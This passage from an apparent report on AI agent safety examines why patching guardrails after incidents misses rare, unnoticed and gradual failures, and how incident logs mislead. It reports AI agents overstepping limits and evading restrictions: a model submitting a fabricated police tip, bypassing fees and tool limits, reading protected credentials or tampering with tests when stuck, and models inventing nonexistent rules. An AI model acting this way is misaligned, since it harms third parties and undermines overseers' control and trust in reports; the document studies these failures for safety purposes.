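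After the verifier rejected something, agents went on to complete between 6% and 26% of tasks, depending on the model and setting. These low rates mostly reflect weak agents, which completed only 21.3% of tasks when nothing went wrong, compared with 18.7% when the verifier rejected something and no other error occurred. The verifier's effect on cost is clearer. Agents used between 2.0 and 2.8 times as much text with a verifier, and model providers usually charge by the amount of text.

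Dantas and colleagues give the finding their lowest rating for certainty because nobody has replicated it. Stronger models have done better. None of the agents completed fewer tasks with the code-based guardrails that Hong and colleagues tested. *RAIL Guard* (Verma, Prasun and Kumar, 2026) tested four commercial models, each in 400 situations where it might use a tool. A check before each tool call, with a chance for the model to revise its plan after a block, reduced unsafe actions from 10.6% to 7.1% of runs. The paper gives inconsistent figures for task completion, about 70% in the text and half that in a chart, but neither fell when the researchers added the check.

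The researchers work for the company that makes RAIL Guard, and the benefit was modest. It was even smaller in system administration, the category closest to the work PocketOS's agent was doing. There, the models still took unsafe actions in 16.5% of runs, down from 21.5%.

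## Risks that patching cannot catch

A team writes a patch, even a broad one, only after someone has noticed a failure. Some failures do so much damage that even one is too many, and others go unnoticed. Patching handles five classes of risk poorly for one or both of these reasons.

| Class of risk | Example | When a patch becomes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible first events | An agent publishes patients' records | After a loss that nobody can undo |
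| Rare events | An agent wipes live data once in 100,000 runs | After a loss, perhaps years into use |
| Unnoticed harm | An agent sends false information to an outside organisation | When somebody finds it, if anybody does |
| Harm from interactions | Every tool works as designed and private details still leak | After a loss, if somebody recognises it as one |
| Gradual loss of safety margin | Reviewers approve more changes and read fewer of them | After several safeguards have missed the same problem |

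A team that relies on patching responds to irreversible and rare events only after the loss it wanted to avoid, and it can't respond to unnoticed harm until somebody finds it. Interactions and gradual decline can delay or prevent a response, because the logs may show nothing wrong until a serious loss occurs, and sometimes even afterward.

### When one loss is too many

Leveson objected to fly-fix-fly because each kind of accident had to happen once before anyone fixed its cause. That is tolerable for many agent failures, since a developer can restore a deleted test database in minutes. But nobody can make patients' records private again once strangers have copied them, and a guardrail added the next day protects only other patients.

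How much patching helps depends on how often the failure would otherwise happen. Suppose a team that did nothing would suffer an average of *m* failures of a certain kind over the life of its agent. Suppose also that the failures happen independently, and that the team's patch is perfect, so the first failure is also the last. The team then suffers one failure or none, and the expected number is simply the probability of at least one:

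expected failures with perfect patching = 1 − e^(−*m*)

| Expected failures without patching (*m*) | With perfect patching | Share prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 90% |
| 1 | 0.63 | 37% |
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 5% |

Patching is therefore very effective against a failure that would have happened ten times, but it barely reduces the risk from one that had about a one-in-ten chance of happening. The remaining risk matters little if the failure is minor, but it is serious if the failure would expose every customer's records.

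Patching looks better across a whole industry. If 100 companies each expect 0.1 failures, they expect ten in total, but they would suffer only one if they all installed the same perfect patch after the first failure at any of them. Companies don't seem to do this reliably, since Railway left its API unchanged for nine months after the Replit deletion made the news.

Insurers have long relied on past losses in a similar way, offering limited cover for a new technology and extending it as claims data accumulate. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, argue that this won't work for agents. The tasks that agents can complete on their own are doubling in length about every four months, so the data are out of date before anyone can build a good model from them. For the worst losses, such as the collapse of critical infrastructure, they propose special institutions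 and government backstops. Trout's employer specialises in insuring AI and has an interest in a new approach, but the argument about outdated data applies equally to a team with its own incident log.

### What a clean record shows

A team that has seen no failures may conclude that they are too rare to worry about. Suppose it has watched *n* runs without one. If every run has the same probability *p* of failing, and the runs are independent, the probability of a clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a record this clean would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

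(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 10,000 clean runs, the bound is 3 in 10,000, or 300 failures in a million runs. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the record can't rule out 300. (The same rule gives the 6% limit for the AIR framework's 50 household tasks without a false alarm.)

The team would need three million clean runs to bring the bound down to one in a million. That would take more than eight years at 1,000 runs a day. Few teams will keep an agent unchanged for that long, and clean runs with an old model are weak evidence about a new one.

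The calculation also assumes that past runs resemble future ones. In the earlier example of a production password left in a project folder, the safe runs before June gave no evidence about what would happen in June, when a task first led the agent to open the file. Repeated tasks also add less evidence than new ones. If the 10,000 runs consist of 100 tasks repeated 100 times each, and the danger depends mainly on the task, the team has closer to 100 independent tests, and the upper bound rises to about 3%.

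Failures can also be correlated across companies. Trout and colleagues estimate that more than 80% of deployments depend on just three model providers, so a defect in one widely used model could harm many customers at once. An average of 300 failures per million runs might mean losses spread steadily over time, or very few losses for a year and then hundreds in one afternoon.

Patches for rare failures are hard to check. Suppose an agent destroys live data about once in 10,000 runs, and the team adds a guardrail after the first loss. If the next 10,000 runs pass without a loss, that is weak evidence that the guardrail works, because there was a 37% chance of the same result without it. The team would need about 30,000 runs without a loss to be reasonably confident that the rate had fallen. Replaying the original failure is much quicker, but it tests only whether the guardrail blocks that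 one way of destroying data.

### The next type of incident

A team with plenty of incidents has a different problem, which is how many of the next ones its existing patches could stop. Suppose it has recorded 100 incidents and sorted them into types, and 30 of the 100 are the only examples of their type. The Good–Turing estimate, which takes its name from the codebreakers I. J. Good and Alan Turing, puts the probability that the next incident is of a new type at about 30%:

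probability of a new type ≈ incidents of types seen once ÷ all incidents

Any one of the 100 incidents, had it come last, would have been new only if no other incident shared its type, which is true of 30 of them.

If the team then blocked every type of incident it had seen, and every block worked perfectly, it would prevent about 70% of future incidents. The remaining 30% would be of types it had never seen, and the estimate does not measure how serious they would be.

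The estimate assumes that incidents are independent and that the mix of incident types stays the same, so a new model or tool can make it inaccurate. Existing guardrails also distort it by suppressing repeats of known types. Even if the assumptions hold, an estimate from 100 incidents could easily be off by ten percentage points.

The estimate also depends on what counts as a type. One engineer might group the Replit and PocketOS deletions together as "agent deletes live data". Another might separate them, because one agent sent commands to a shared database and the other made a web request with a forgotten token. Finer sorting produces more types seen only once, which raises the estimate. For planning patches, it makes sense to group incidents that a single guardrail could block, so that a new type is one that the existing guardrails would let through.

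### Harm that nobody notices

All these calculations assume that somebody notices every failure. Customers complain when their data disappears, but many other mistakes produce no complaint.

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. On one page, the Philadelphia police asked for information about an unsolved murder. The model submitted a made-up tip, claiming to have seen someone who matched the description near the scene. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), which draws on a police statement, Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. Until then, the police had not known about the tip, which their website had flagged as spam and no investigator had received.

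By the earlier definitions, this was closer to a near miss than an incident. If a false tip had reached detectives, it could have wasted their time or cast suspicion on an innocent person, and they might never have learned that an AI agent wrote it.

Anthropic made the case public on 9 October. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, bypassing a token or fee that protected data, and using URL-shortening services to evade limits on a web-fetching tool. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world effects. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the company explained most of them as forms of "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it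 can't complete a task as given.

Anthropic found most of the cases in a review of transcripts that it had begun in July. The review started with cybersecurity tests and then widened to other runs in which Claude could have reached the internet (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*). Without the review, most of these cases might have stayed hidden, although the operator of one URL-shortening service did contact Anthropic. Rijo also notes that the company gave no count of the incidents or of the transcripts it reviewed. So outsiders can't estimate how often the behaviour occurred or what share of it went unnoticed.

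If a team that waits for failures notices each harm independently with probability *d*, the average number of harms up to and including the first one noticed is 1/*d*. When *d* is 5%, that average is 20, so an average of 19 harms go unnoticed before the team starts work on a patch. The wait can be much longer, and there is about a 5% chance that the first 58 harms all go unnoticed.

A clean record is also weaker evidence of safety when failures go unnoticed. If the team notices only a share *d* of failures, the upper bound on the failure rate after *n* apparently clean runs rises from 3/*n* to 3/(*nd*). For 10,000 such runs and a *d* of 5%, the bound rises from 300 failures per million runs to 6,000.

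Using a single detection rate, *d*, for every kind of harm is a simplification. Suppose a team notices every deleted database but no false tips, and the two are equally common. Its average *d* is 50%, which suggests that it will notice a problem after about two harms. But the team will never write a patch for false tips, however many its agents send.

Estimating *d* is difficult because a team would have to know about the harms it missed. Anthropic has some evidence from its search for the more serious cases, the cybersecurity incidents of 2026. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that two affected organisations had not detected the activity themselves. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that a first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a January incident because it left out a relevant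 set of transcripts. A much wider scan, of 481 million, found all four known incidents and no others as serious. This is encouraging, but a scan that caught only half of such incidents would still have a 6% chance of catching all four. The searchers also knew about those four in advance, which may have influenced how they designed the scan.

### Harm when every part works

Some harm is hard to recognise because no part of the system reports an error. When the calendar agent leaked information to Bob, for instance, every tool call succeeded. Connecting more agents creates more opportunities for this kind of harm. Reid and colleagues warn that agents that are safe individually may be unsafe together, so testing each one separately doesn't show that the whole system is safe.

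Teams can patch an interaction once they understand it, but incident reviews often start by looking for what broke. A team that finds nothing broken may settle for a rule against the final command.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, looked for such risks in advance. They studied a coding agent that an AI company uses on its own software, where it might eventually influence the code that trains and tests later models. Their main concern was that the company's staff could lose the ability to restrict, inspect, undo or stop the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm. They considered estimating its probability but had nothing to base an estimate on, because no such catastrophe has ever happened.

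They had no access to a real company's systems either, so they described a generic company based on published safety policies, technical reports, legislation and research. They assumed it already had reasonable safeguards, including sandboxes, automated monitoring and human review of the agent's code, and asked what could still go wrong.

Carlucci and colleagues began with System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), a method related to STPA for systems that are still mostly plans. Analysts take a document that describes how people intend to control a system and check that each control loop is complete, that someone holds each safety responsibility, and that the controllers coordinate with each other. These checks led them to raise about 50 points. The public documents were fairly detailed about sandboxes, access controls and monitoring, but much vaguer about who was in charge of them.

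Four important tasks had no named owner: maintaining the access policy, assessing catastrophic risk, reporting incidents, and deciding to pause or restrict the agent. The documents also described the tools that enforce rules, such as the list of commands an agent may run, without identifying who writes the rules. Code reviewers check changes one at a time, so a series of exceptions that each seem reasonable could leave the agent with far more freedom than anyone intended. Patching has the same weakness if a team judges each new rule or exception only by the incident that prompted it.

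Carlucci and colleagues also found that somebody had the authority to expand the agent's use before an audit was complete, but nobody had matching authority to reduce it. A company in that position might detect a problem and then lose time working out who could act on it. They caution that these are gaps in the public record, and companies may well have assigned the responsibilities internally without saying so.

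The STPA covers what happens when somebody does act. Its control structure has a safety and security team at the top, followed by a software engineer, the agent, and the company's code. One of the safety team's commands is to shut down a running copy of the agent. The unsafe control actions in the analysis include giving that command too late, after the agent has produced something harmful.

A shutdown can come too late even when the monitor detects the problem, the staff follow the rules and the shutdown command works. The team may recognise the danger but have to follow a slow approval procedure, or the warning may sit in a queue before anyone sees it. The monitor may also take too long to raise the alarm. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so an agent could have done the same thing 200 times during a monitoring delay of 30 minutes.

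A team that investigated an accident like this could find the delay, but it might easily conclude instead that the monitor needed to be more accurate. Greater accuracy would not help, because the warning would still arrive after the damage. The remedies would be to check the action before it runs, or to let the monitor suspend the agent while people decide what to do.

### Gradual loss of safety margin

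Safeguards that work well when a company installs them can weaken without anything breaking. Carlucci and colleagues studied this using the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM). In FRAM, analysts describe a system as a set of connected activities, then ask what happens if several of them vary at once, each within its acceptable range.

The model has six activities: the developer's work with the agent, the agent's coding, the review and merging of its changes, the monitoring of its sessions, the provision of computing infrastructure, and the setting of policies. Two features matter most. The policies affect all the day-to-day work at once, and the monitors examine a session only after it ends, so a warning may arrive after the company has merged the code. Four patterns follow from these connections.

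The first pattern is called correlated control drift. Staff grant exceptions so that work can continue, remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and leave the review requirements unchanged while the agent produces more and more code. Each decision is sensible, but the same pressures drive all of them, so the controls weaken together.

Incident counts are a poor guide to the risk of rare accidents. Suppose, for illustration, that four independent checks each miss 10% of dangerous changes. A change causes an accident only if all four miss it, which happens to 1 in 10,000. If each check weakens until it misses 20%, 16 in 10,000 get through. With 100 dangerous changes a year, the average time between accidents falls from 100 years to about six. The risk is 16 times higher, yet the team will probably see no accidents for several years in either case. If the checks tend to miss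 the same changes, the risk is higher still.

Removing rules that have never caught anything is especially problematic when they guard against rare events. A rule against something that happens about once in ten years has a 90% chance of catching nothing in its first year, so a year without a catch gives the team almost no information about whether to keep it.

Replacing the model can suddenly create a gap in monitoring, because the monitors are still set up for the old model. Carlucci and colleagues think this is most likely when staff get a new model before the company has finished testing it or updated the monitors. In principle, this is the easiest of the four patterns to manage, because the company knows the date of the change and can recheck its safeguards beforehand.

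Another pattern, codebase saturation, develops over months. The agent reads the company's existing code before it writes more, and some of that code is its own earlier work. It also writes tests and documentation. If the agent consistently overlooks something, such as permission checks, its tests may miss it too. Reviewers then compare new code with a standard the agent helped set.

In the last pattern, a reviewer reads the agent's explanation before its code, and may then look for confirmation that the code does what the agent intended instead of asking what else it does. Even a careful reviewer with plenty of time can do this. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode for a similar reason. A company could ask its human reviewers to read the code first.

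None of this shows that the patterns occur in practice. FRAM works best when analysts can watch people at work, but Carlucci and colleagues had only descriptions of how the work should be done. They discarded two patterns, one because the assumed safeguards made it unrealistic and the other because it amounted to ordinary software quality control. The rising approval rates in *Habituation at the Gate* offer some independent support for drift, but they cover only one of the safeguards. FRAM also assumes that people and machines are doing their best under imperfect conditions, so it is poorly suited to an agent that deliberately evades its monitors.

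### Getting a warning before the loss

A team can patch an agent after a near miss instead of waiting for a loss, and near misses are usually more common. Suppose a hazard produces ten near misses for every loss, in random order. If the team notices every near miss, it has a 10 in 11 chance (91%) of getting a warning before the first loss. If it notices only one in ten, the chance falls to 50%.

Near misses are easy to overlook because they leave no victim to complain. Even the police didn't know about the false tip, which their website had flagged as spam, until Anthropic told them. A warning also helps only if someone acts on it. Railway had a warning when a customer deleted the wrong volume, but it didn't change the API, and eleven days later PocketOS lost its data.

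Sharing reports between companies would help with rare events in particular. Trout and colleagues recommend a voluntary, anonymous database for AI incidents, modelled on the one NASA runs for aviation. They also cite the Closed Claims Project, which pooled data from medical malpractice claims, and credit its recommendations with helping to sharply reduce deaths. This is a serious point in favour of learning from failures, although the doctors learned from harm that patients had already suffered.

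Monitoring reduces unnoticed harm by raising *d*. If a team's review of transcripts increases the share of harms it notices from 5% to 50%, the average number of harms before it can begin a patch falls from 20 to two. Live monitoring can also stop an action before any harm occurs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that blocks flagged actions in real time, as well as wider monitoring of the company's own agents. According to Rijo, the company's new tooling blocked every case in the October disclosure, but Anthropic already knew about those cases, so the result is little evidence of how the tooling will perform on behaviour that nobody has yet discovered. Anthropic seems to accept this, since it kept live internet access off in its internal tests until it could confirm that the tooling was reliable.

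A company can also watch for drift directly. Carlucci and colleagues suggest tracking the time between an alert and a response, the amount of agent-written code per reviewer, the quality of sampled reviews, and the number and age of exceptions to the rules. If the backlog of exceptions doubles, a team can fix it without waiting for an accident. But the team has to decide in advance what to measure, which is a modest form of prior analysis.

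Staged release, which Reid and colleagues also recommend, limits how much harm a failure can do, but early stages can miss rare failures. If the first stage after simulation consists of 10,000 real runs, a failure that happens once in 1,000 runs is almost certain to appear, while one that happens once in 100,000 has only about a 10% chance of appearing. Small stages reduce the damage from a defect that affects every user at once, but they do less about drift, because the early stages take place when the safeguards are new and people are paying attention.

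With these measures in place, the strongest remaining reason for prior analysis is that some irreversible events give no warning. But analysts can miss those events too. Carlucci and colleagues used language models to suggest some of their scenarios and patterns, and they describe the results as candidates, not a complete list. They expect other analysts would identify different hazards from the same documents. They also didn't rank their findings, because they had no data on frequency, so a company using the list would still have to decide which hazards to address first.

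The false tip shows how easily a plausible list can leave something out. ABC News reports that Anthropic had told Claude not to open or log in to accounts, buy anything, fill in personal details or send anything destructive. Anthropic had evidently considered what an agent might do on other people's websites, but its instructions didn't rule out submitting forms.

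## What patching does to incident data

Patching an agent changes the evidence a team later uses to judge it. If a guardrail stops a harmful command, there is no harm to report, so the team logs fewer incidents even if the agent keeps attempting the command. Teams use these logs to choose their next patch and to set occurrence scores in FMEA, so a misleading log can lead them to fix the wrong problem.

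### From runs to reports

A harmful action reaches the log only if the agent attempts it, no guardrail blocks it, somebody notices the harm, and somebody reports it. The expected count is therefore:

reported incidents = runs × attempt rate × share not blocked × share noticed × share reported

Suppose an agent works for a year without a guardrail, and the team then adds one. In the second year, the agent gets twice as much work, and a new model doubles the attempt rate, which is the share of runs in which the agent tries to do something harmful. In both years, people notice half of the harms and report half of those they notice.

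| | Year 1, no guardrail | Year 2, with guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| Attempt rate | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Attempts | 100 | 400 |
| Blocked attempts | 0 | 360 (90%) |
| Harms | 100 | 40 |
| Harms noticed | 50 | 20 |
| Harms reported | 25 | 10 |

The guardrail reduced harms by 60% even though the agent did twice as much work, so the rate per run fell by 80%. Without the guardrail, there would have been 400 harms in the second year.

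A team that sees only the reports knows that they fell from 25 to 10 but not that attempts quadrupled, so it may not realise how much now depends on the guardrail. If an update switched the guardrail off for a month, the agent would cause about 33 harms that month instead of three.

The team can't tell why the count fell, either. Suppose the second year had been like the first, with no guardrail and 100 harms, except that staff reported only a fifth of the harms they noticed. The log would still have contained 10 reports. Or suppose the guardrail worked as in the table, and staff noticed and reported all 40 of the remaining harms. The count would have risen from 25 to 40 even though harm fell by 60%.

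### Before and after a patch

Dividing reports by runs corrects for the extra work. In the table, it gives the right answer, a fall of 80%, but only because the shares of failures noticed and reported stayed the same. Those shares may well change around the time of a patch, because a serious failure makes people more alert. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) cites a study of US commercial aviation in which accidents helped predict later voluntary reports. If an agent's users react the same way, reports could rise even after a patch that worked.

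Chance can make an ineffective patch look effective. Suppose failures happen at random, twice a month on average, and the team adds a guardrail after a month with six. The next month will probably have about two, even if the guardrail does nothing.

Trout and colleagues compared an industry-wide index of recorded AI incidents with an index of AI use. Incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, but use grew so much faster that the ratio of incidents to use fell by more than 80%. They suggest that AI systems could be becoming more reliable, but also suspect that under-reporting is growing as AI failures become routine and attract less coverage, which would lower the ratio too. They had only three annual data points, and their incident index mixed harms with lawsuits and with misuse that companies had stopped.

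Laboratory tests avoid most of these problems. Xiao and colleagues ran the AIR framework in repeated rounds on the same tasks, with and without generating new rules, and incidents recurred much more often without them. A company with a live agent can rarely make this comparison, since its tasks, users and model all change while it is patching.

### Blocked attempts and detours

Even in a laboratory, a count of harms can understate how often an agent attempts them. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) counted attempts and effects separately. Under one set of test conditions, Llama 3.1 attempted a violation in 82% of cases and succeeded in 41%. The environment blocked the rest, so a record of outcomes alone would have missed half of the attempts. Newer models may behave quite differently, but attempts would still outnumber effects for any agent that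 a guardrail stops.

A blocked agent may also try another route. If the team monitors only the original route, the failure no longer appears in the log even though it still happens. The closest measurement is in *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), in which coding agents faced barriers that no legitimate repair could remove. Some responded with unsafe workarounds, such as trying to read protected credentials or tampering with the tests. Gemini 3.5 Flash did this in 18% of runs, and three other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 3% to 4%. Every unsafe request came after the agent had seen enough evidence to conclude that it was stuck. When the researchers gave the agents a way to hand the task back, these workarounds became rare.

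The barriers in that experiment weren't patches, and the researchers were watching for workarounds. The experiment shows that agents sometimes work around barriers, but not how often a real company would fail to notice.

A guardrail's log may not show what the guardrail missed, because a rule doesn't record actions it fails to recognise. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, rebuilt 96 publicly reported agent incidents as offline tests. With checks on tools in place, such as lists of permitted actions and spending caps, five current models caused harm in about 4% of runs. The researchers then wrote variants of some of the tests to get round the checks, and harm rose to 28%. The successful variants kept the same action and changed only the form that the check looked for. Because the researchers made these changes deliberately, the 28% doesn't estimate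 how often agents would get round the checks by themselves.

### "Missing guardrail" as a cause

After a patch, the easiest cause to record is the lack of the guardrail that was just added. This is true of almost any incident, so it explains very little. The PocketOS record could list "no confirmation before volume deletion" and leave out the token's excessive permissions, the backups stored inside the volume and the agent's wrong guess about staging. If every record is like this, a team with ten incidents won't notice if six of them involved a token with excessive permissions.

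*Replication of Agentic Security Events* tested the causes of harm in 208 runs by having the same model choose the first harmful step again with one thing changed. Removing the task's request for the step, or the pressure to take it, at least halved the harm in 63 runs. Warning the agent about a hazard it hadn't seen had the same effect in 53. In 62 runs, several changes worked, so those runs had more than one cause. An incident log could have recorded a missing guardrail as the cause of all 208, although clearer instructions would have helped in some cases and better information in others.

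Public reports often lack the detail needed for a better explanation. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) examines EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could have let an attacker steal confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Researchers found the flaw and Microsoft fixed it. From the public record, Ezell and colleagues could tell that Copilot's software had failed to filter the incoming instructions and the outgoing data, but not whether the model had mistaken the instructions for the user's or recognised them as an outsider's and followed them anyway.

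The stated cause may also be entirely wrong. A headline blamed an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error. Automated systems that write patches can make similar mistakes. In an experiment in *Phantom Guardrails* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), language models read records of a simple board game and chose guardrails to prevent the failures they found. Every move in the records was legal. In 15 of 60 runs where some games contained a harmless repeated square, the models enabled a guardrail to enforce a rule that didn't exist and cited violations that had never happened. They never did this when the records had no such pattern.

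One model produced 11 of those 15 inventions, and two of the five models produced none, so the problem depends heavily on the model. The inventions also stopped when the researchers told the models that the list of rules was complete. But in a system that only adds guardrails, a false one stays, because it does no visible harm and the failure it targets never happens. An engineer who later reads the record would think the guardrail was working perfectly.

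### Evidence lost in the repair

A good repair can destroy the evidence of what went wrong. The team restores the database, replaces the password, rewrites the prompt and perhaps changes the model. Each step makes sense, but afterwards nobody can rerun the failure as it happened. Ezell and colleagues point out that investigators may need the same model version and software environment to reconstruct an incident. They recommend keeping three kinds of information:

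- **Activity logs:** the prompts, the outside text the agent read, its reasoning and actions, and the inputs and outputs of each component around the model, including guardrails.
- **System records:** the exact versions of the model and its software, settings such as the random seed, and a log of every change.
- **Tool information:** each tool's version and powers, how the agent got access to it, any errors, and the tool's state before, during and after the agent used it.

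For PocketOS, the tool information would have included the token's permissions, which Crane discovered only after the deletion.

Keeping all this takes storage space and puts users' privacy at risk, since the logs can contain personal messages and company secrets. Ezell and colleagues therefore suggest putting redacted logs in the incident report, keeping the complete ones for investigators who ask, and deleting logs after a default period unless an investigation needs them. In 2025 Anthropic's default retention period for customers' data was 30 days. That would be too short for harm like the false murder tip, which Anthropic found in transcripts of its own tests after 72 days. Some customers have agreements under which the provider stores nothing.

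Nobody seems to have measured how often repairs destroy evidence about agents, but published reports lack much of it. Wang, Alam and colleagues could not reproduce 12 of their 108 tests with any model. Seven of the 12 involved destructive actions or cloud systems, and the reports described the harmful command but little of what led up to it. The companies may have lost that information or chosen not to publish it.

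### When the count becomes a target

If managers reward a team for having fewer incidents, the team can lower the count by making the agent safer or by reporting less. Suppose the target for the year after the guardrail is five reports instead of ten. The team could halve the number of harms from 40 to 20, which might take months of engineering. It could also reach five by reporting a quarter of the harms it notices instead of half. People can do this without lying, by recording borderline cases as near misses or user mistakes.

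The evidence for this comes from people in other fields. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* cites interviews in which pilots in Greece said that fear of blame, stigma and career damage discourages them from reporting incidents. Companies seem to be reluctant too. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents to US securities filings by the companies involved, and found that the companies had disclosed fewer than 2% of the incidents in those filings. But the filings only have to cover risks that matter to investors, so many of the omissions were probably legal and unrelated to any target.

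Researchers have measured only some of these distortions on AI agents. Experiments show that a count of harms misses blocked attempts, that agents sometimes get around a barrier in an unsafe way, and that automated patch-writers can invent causes. The claim about before-and-after comparisons is inferred from arithmetic, the claim about destroyed evidence from how investigators work, and the claim about discouraged reporting from aviation. No published study seems to have followed a company's log through a series of patches and compared it with a full count of harms.

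### The Agent Incident Registry

Public catalogues have the same gaps as the reports they collect. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) describe the most detailed one for agents in *The Agent Incident Registry*. They searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, company disclosures, court records and the press, and found 602 candidates. After merging 115 duplicates, they had 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. Each record needed a working source and a quotation that supported it. A second person checked all the records but could see the first person's labels, so the check wasn't an independent test of the coding.

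| How the event became public | Records | Harm to a real party |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an adversary | 92 | 87 |
| Disclosure of a vulnerability | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Only 184 of the 487 records (38%) are incidents in which a real party was harmed. That share depends mostly on how many vulnerabilities and demonstrations researchers published, so it isn't the probability that an agent's failure will cause harm.

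The Agent Incident Registry offers little evidence about which guardrails work. In 390 of its 487 records, the sources don't explain how the controls performed. Kumar and colleagues note that people seldom report controls that hold, so the other 97 couldn't provide a fair success rate either. Because the tools each agent had access to are unknown in all 487 records, a reader can't check whether agents with fewer permissions did less damage, which a team would want to know before choosing a structural fix.

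Kumar and colleagues warn against using their counts to estimate how often agents fail, how risky a vendor is or how well controls work. For example, among the records in which a generative AI system acted, 54% of those about fully autonomous systems involved real harm, compared with 8% of those about assistants that mostly respond to a user. Autonomy may well make agents more dangerous, but these figures can't show by how much, because 76 of the 83 records about assistants came from vulnerability disclosures and research demonstrations, which rarely involve a victim.

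The catalogue is more useful for finding gaps in tests. InjecAgent, a well-known set of 1,054 test cases for agents, consists entirely of attacks with planted instructions, so it covers none of the 92 failures without an adversary. Wang, Alam and colleagues found a similar mismatch in their own collection: no attacker was involved in 62 of the 72 real-world incidents that harmed someone, but 88 of the 89 demonstrations by researchers involved one. A team that prioritized based on published research would probably focus too much on attackers and too little on ordinary mistakes.

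Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents. Errors in the original reports are probably a bigger problem than this commercial interest. Wang, Alam and colleagues checked their 253 records against the most detailed sources they could find. They corrected 76, usually changing a number, a date or a model's name, and found that the sources contradicted two more.

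### What reaches the public databases

General databases of AI incidents rely mainly on news reports. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps between a harm and a database entry. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise that AI caused it, keep a record, and get that record to a person who will report it. The report then has to reach the database and be accepted. A shocking chatbot reply to an English-speaking user can pass all these steps in a day, while a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country may never be recognised as the cause of a harm.

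Each database's methods add further biases. Volunteers submit reports to the AI Incident Database, and when Mengesha and colleagues checked, 123 named people had made 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) adds that one person often submits many of the articles on an incident, so the number of articles doesn't measure public interest. The OECD's monitor automatically groups news stories in four-day windows, so it may count an incident twice if a newspaper covers it again a week later. In a third database, AIAAIC, 47% of the incidents examined in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) took place in the United States. That share may partly reflect where companies use AI, but the effect of use can't be separated from that of coverage using the databases alone.

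Coverage can also change as a technology matures. News attention per fatal air accident rose between 1996 and 2017, while accidents became less frequent. Trout and colleagues expect the opposite for AI, that each failure will get less coverage as failures become ordinary. Either way, a trend in news-based counts could come from editors' choices as much as from changes in safety.

### Guardrails that add data

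Defenders of patching can reply that a guardrail often improves the data by recording events that nobody would otherwise have noticed. The guardrails in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), for example, check each proposed tool call, and when they reject one, they record the reason and let the agent try again. If the agent uses up its retries, they block the call and send the whole history to a person. In the earlier example, a guardrail like this would have given the team records of 360 blocked attempts in the second year, compared with 25 incident reports in the first. The team could have learned from those attempts without anyone being harmed.

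Keeping the guardrail's log avoids the worst distortion, the loss of blocked attempts, so a patch need not leave the team less informed about the danger it addresses. But the log covers only attempts the guardrail detects, and it can make the guardrail look better than it is. With 360 blocked attempts and 10 reported harms, the team might calculate that the guardrail stops 97% of attempts. The true figure is 90%, because every blocked attempt is logged but only a quarter of the 40 harms were reported.

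The log also needs careful reading, because a blocked call isn't always a near miss. The guardrail in *LEANGUARD* (2026) refuses calls whose effects it can't determine, such as general shell commands, whether or not they are dangerous. In the medical tests, the guardrail refused to register a patient, and most of the later calls failed because the patient didn't exist. *LEANGUARD* reports the medical results separately for this reason. A team that counted every rejected call as a near miss would record many near misses from that one refusal. Counting runs with at least one blocked attempt is safer, but someone still has to read a sample of those runs to find out how many were dangerous.

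More detection can also make an agent look worse. Trout and colleagues note companies that invest more in finding violations find more of them. A manager who sees 360 blocked attempts after a year with 25 reports may think the patch caused the problem. The team can avoid this misreading by reporting blocked attempts and harms separately and stating when it started counting each.

### Trying a guardrail silently first

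Before a team lets a new guardrail block anything, it can run the guardrail in shadow mode, which checks real tool calls and records the ones it would have stopped. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a process in which engineers first run each new policy in shadow mode on a sample of live traffic, then let it block actions in a limited rollout, with a person approving every activation. Shadow mode improves the before-and-after comparison because the team counts attempts by the same rule in both periods.

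*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) reports a trial of a monitor that checks a working agent for plausible but made-up output. On its first day, it flagged repeated star ratings as made-up text. About ten sources used that rating format, so the false alarm would have come back every day. The researchers fixed the problem within hours, and the monitor then ran for 26 days without flagging anything. This is encouraging, but by the rule of three the monitor could still raise false alarms on up to about one day in nine. A run without flags also doesn't show that the monitor would catch a real failure.

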